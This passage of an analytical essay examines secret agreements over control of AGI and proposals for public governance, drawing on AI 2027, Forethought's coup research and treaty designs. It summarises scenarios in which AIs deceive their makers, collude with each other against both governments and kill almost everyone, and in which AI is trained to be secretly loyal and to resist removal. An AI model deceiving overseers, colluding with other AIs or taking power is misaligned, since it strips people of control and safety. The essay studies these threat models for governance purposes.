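Kokotajlo gives no data to support the three-to-nine-month gap, and he accepts that AGI would be hard to hide if training it required, for example, millions of conversations with customers. Since he wrote the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who would probably notice a much stronger model.

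Kokotajlo's remedy is a set of public promises. Chief executives would declare that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Once their models reached certain scores, companies would publish the results of their best internal systems and let at least 10,000 outside researchers study those systems under monitoring. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the systems safe, and let employees criticize those reasons in public. Kokotajlo used to think such openness would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He admits that a small group would still make the decisions, and that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

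### The bargains in *AI 2027*

In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is slightly ahead of a Chinese one called DeepCent. A whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best AI may be working against its makers, and the White House sets up a committee of executives and officials to oversee the project. The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee votes to slow down.

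If it votes to keep racing, OpenBrain pulls further ahead and China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning. Two years later, after a huge arms buildup, the countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one that is supposed to serve them both. Both governments know the text of the treaty, but not that the two AIs have made the deal to serve themselves. The jointly designed AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

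If the committee votes to slow down, the first important bargain is between the president and the leaders of five trailing American companies, who agree not to resist a partial government takeover in return for places in the project. A group of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, then controls the AI. They all have to approve any change to its goals, and each can read the others' conversations with it, so nobody can secretly use it to plot. Before the 2028 election they give both parties equal help from the AI, partly because a member might otherwise expose them. But when voters ask who controls the AI, the vice president mentions a group of experts and gives no details.

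Talks with China fail at first because neither side trusts the technical checks or wants to be seen giving in. DeepCent's AI, which does not share its makers' goals, then secretly offers to betray its makers. It and the American AI agree on two treaties. A public "decoy" promises peace on terms both countries like, while the real treaty gives the American side most of the resources in space. The White House gets a full report, but Beijing hears only about the decoy, so China joins an agreement without knowing its terms. China's government falls around 2030.

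*AI 2027* shows how a published treaty could conceal a second one, but it is not evidence that this will happen. It describes its forecast as much less grounded after 2026 and recommends neither of its endings. It also assumes that one American company, OpenBrain, is far ahead of the others. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. Companies that close to the lead would probably demand more than a seat on a committee.

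### Secret loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, that people who control an AI's training might not need an agreement with a rival or a government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their description of AI that is secretly loyal to one actor while pretending to put the law and the good of society first. A few compromised systems could produce an entire workforce with the same loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their employees with loyal AI.

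A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how an executive and a few trusted researchers could instead use unrestricted access to an unreleased system to gather power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that insiders at a company building military AI could plant hidden instructions in the system.

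Secret loyalties could also solve the commitment problem for the people who share them. If two executives trained an AI to obey them both and to resist any attempt to remove either, they would not have to rely on each other's word after the transition. Outsiders would be worse off, because the secret agreement would be hard to break. The executives would still have to trust each other until the AI was in place. In *AI 2027*, some executives consider such a plan but hold back, partly because their allies might betray them.

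An appendix to *AI 2027* refers readers to the coups report and lists several safeguards:

- Developers could train military AI to follow the law, and test repeatedly whether anyone can get it to help with a coup.
- They could train AI that does research to refuse to secretly change the goals of later models.
- They could share powerful capabilities widely, so that no faction has much better AI than the others.
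- They could allow the most dangerous uses only while many people are watching.

The second safeguard matters because a chief executive could order an obedient AI to make its successor secretly loyal. Testers who examined only the current model might miss the problem. The appendix notes that such an order would probably not be illegal. These safeguards would restrain the people best placed to adopt them, and the authors expect some of those people to resist.

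### The difficulty of forecasting a secret

Kokotajlo's essay gives rough probabilities for different ways an AI's goals could go wrong, but none for a secret agreement on who controls it. Other published estimates concern related questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. It also cites independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. These figures help gauge the stakes and the time left for bargaining, but not whether anyone would bargain in secret.

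Forecasts about secret agreements would be hard to settle, because an agreement that stays secret looks the same as no agreement. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance that an agreement will exist and come to light by a certain date, which is $pd$ in the earlier notation. A forecast of 2% could reflect a 10% chance of an agreement and a 20% chance of exposure if there is one, or a 2.5% chance of an agreement and an 80% chance of exposure. Two forecasters could therefore give the same answer even though one thinks a secret agreement is four times as likely as the other does.

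### Five open alternatives

Several proposals would settle some of these questions in public. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI development to companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) would have a group of democracies oversee development, on the model of Intelsat, the treaty organization that built a global satellite network. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a ban on superintelligence until it is safe to build.

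The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown."

Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford University proposed in 2020, a company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that they made up a noticeable share of the world economy.

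| Proposal | Who would hold control | What outsiders could see | What would make the promise hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders and the host government | Ownership and voting rights, if the company lists where disclosure rules are strict | Property law, influential investors, and data centers and switches abroad |
| International project | Nine founding countries, led by the United States | The treaty and its voting rules | Kill switches and divided custody of the weights |
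| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody at first; the United States and China would lead the body that governs the ban | The treaty and the limits on training | Chip inspections, sanctions and action against violators |
| *AI 2040* | Companies in several countries, under national regulators | How companies train their AI | The power of the United States and China to destroy each other's computing capacity |
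| Windfall Clause | The company | The promise, if the company publishes it | A contract that a court could enforce |

A company can have many owners and still be controlled by a few of them. In Bostrom's example, a company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that he would prefer to spread votes widely. He also mentions that a company could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize disclosure, and might meet regularly with a government task force. A company could therefore be open to investors everywhere and still have a private understanding with its government.

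In the international project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing limits on its goals would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so together with the United States they would just reach two-thirds. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought all of it and the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone and need only the agreement of five other founders to make major decisions.

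The Windfall Clause would require a company to share money but not control. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and a company has promised 20% of any profits above 1% of that output. If it made $5 trillion in profit, it would give away $800 billion and still decide alone how to use its AGI.

### Would the winner respect these rights?

Bostrom cites the Quebec Agreement as a reason to trust shares more than treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a law, which American courts will then apply. The Constitution gives property stronger protection by requiring the government to compensate owners for what it takes, and foreign owners can sue too. But one of his own examples shows the limits of compensation. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million. The Sioux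 have refused the money because they want the land. An investor who lost a vote over AGI might also want the vote back instead of money, and a ruling that took decades would come too late.

When a reader asked what would stop a company from using AGI to take over the world, Bostrom replied that both the company and its government would have to approve whatever the company did. This is an advantage over a government project, which would need only the government's approval. Requiring both approvals would not help if the company's leaders had already brought the president into their plans, as Kokotajlo expects them to.

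Bostrom and Forethought therefore add physical protections to make the promise harder to break. In one of Bostrom's designs, several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centers. If there were nine countries and the data centers needed messages from at least four to keep running, it would take six countries staying silent to shut them down. Forethought would give all the founders access to kill switches and, if technically feasible, divide the encrypted weights so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

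These measures protect the losers only while the winner depends on hardware they can reach. Half of the international project's data centers would be in the United States, where the government could try to disable the switches before seizing the buildings. The data centers would also have to decrypt the weights to run the model, which might give the host country a chance to copy them. The Forethought proposal also relies on an older form of leverage. The project's founders include countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan, which could threaten not to supply the United States if it went ahead alone. Like Britain's uranium in 1947, this threat gives the most leverage before the other side has the supplies it needs.

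*AI 2040* relies on a blunter threat, that each superpower could destroy the other's computing capacity if it accepted the loss of its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before either side carries out the threat. In one episode, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell. A country might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, or act on a false alarm, because experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

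*AI 2027* suggests that the treaty could eventually enforce itself. Both countries would gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only an AI bound to uphold the treaty. If a country broke the treaty when 30% of its chips were new, it would have to fight the AI on those chips as well as the other country. *AI 2027* calls such an AI impossible today. The AI would also need to have the goals its designers intended, and the race ending shows what could happen if it did not.

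### Would inspections expose secrets?

A ban requires the most intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

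The limits alone would not be effective for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed $10^{24}$ calculations at the start would need fewer than $10^{22}$ after a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to ask permission. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, and verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

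They admit that these measures could leak sensitive information. To reduce the need for inspections, they propose developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves. Ideally, these would confirm what a chip is doing without revealing a company's methods, but they are at an early stage. Until they work, a government would have to weigh the risk of espionage against the risk of a hidden project.

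Ordinary users could also lose privacy. According to the review of *AI 2040*, the plan would give governments physical access to nearly all AI activity. The computing power reserved for conversations that companies are certain not to store would be one millionth of the unprotected amount. The reviewer worries that governments would drop even this small protection. The author who replied thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan could still work with much more private use. Scher and colleagues respond similarly to the charge that their ban would help authoritarian governments, arguing that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence.

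### Could such a deal survive in public?

Some agreements might collapse if voters saw the terms. Friedman makes a related objection to the AI 2040 plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Secrecy might spare both governments a domestic argument over the terms, but each would still want to be ahead.

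The author who replied to the review thought a country that was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, the United States might become keener on one. Bargaining theory also suggests that the room for agreement is greatest when the odds are close to even. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their ban does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits as concern grows.

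Other analysts would keep the question of who controls AGI out of the talks for now. The Center for American Progress warned before the September 2026 dialogue not to expect a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it far more important for both countries to get better at building AI safely than to agree to do the same things. Governments could do all of this in public with little embarrassment, but they could still settle who controls AGI in a private deal.

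A public plan could also turn into a private one. Another reader of the review argued that any government able to carry out *AI 2040* could also carry out a version without its protections for everyone else, and would have reason to prefer that version. The two superpowers could keep the inspections that protect them from each other but quietly drop the privacy rules that protect the public from both governments. The plan's author had already accepted that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but saw the same danger in every other available plan. *AI 2040* would at least leave more companies and countries with advanced AI, and let the public see more of how they train and regulate it.
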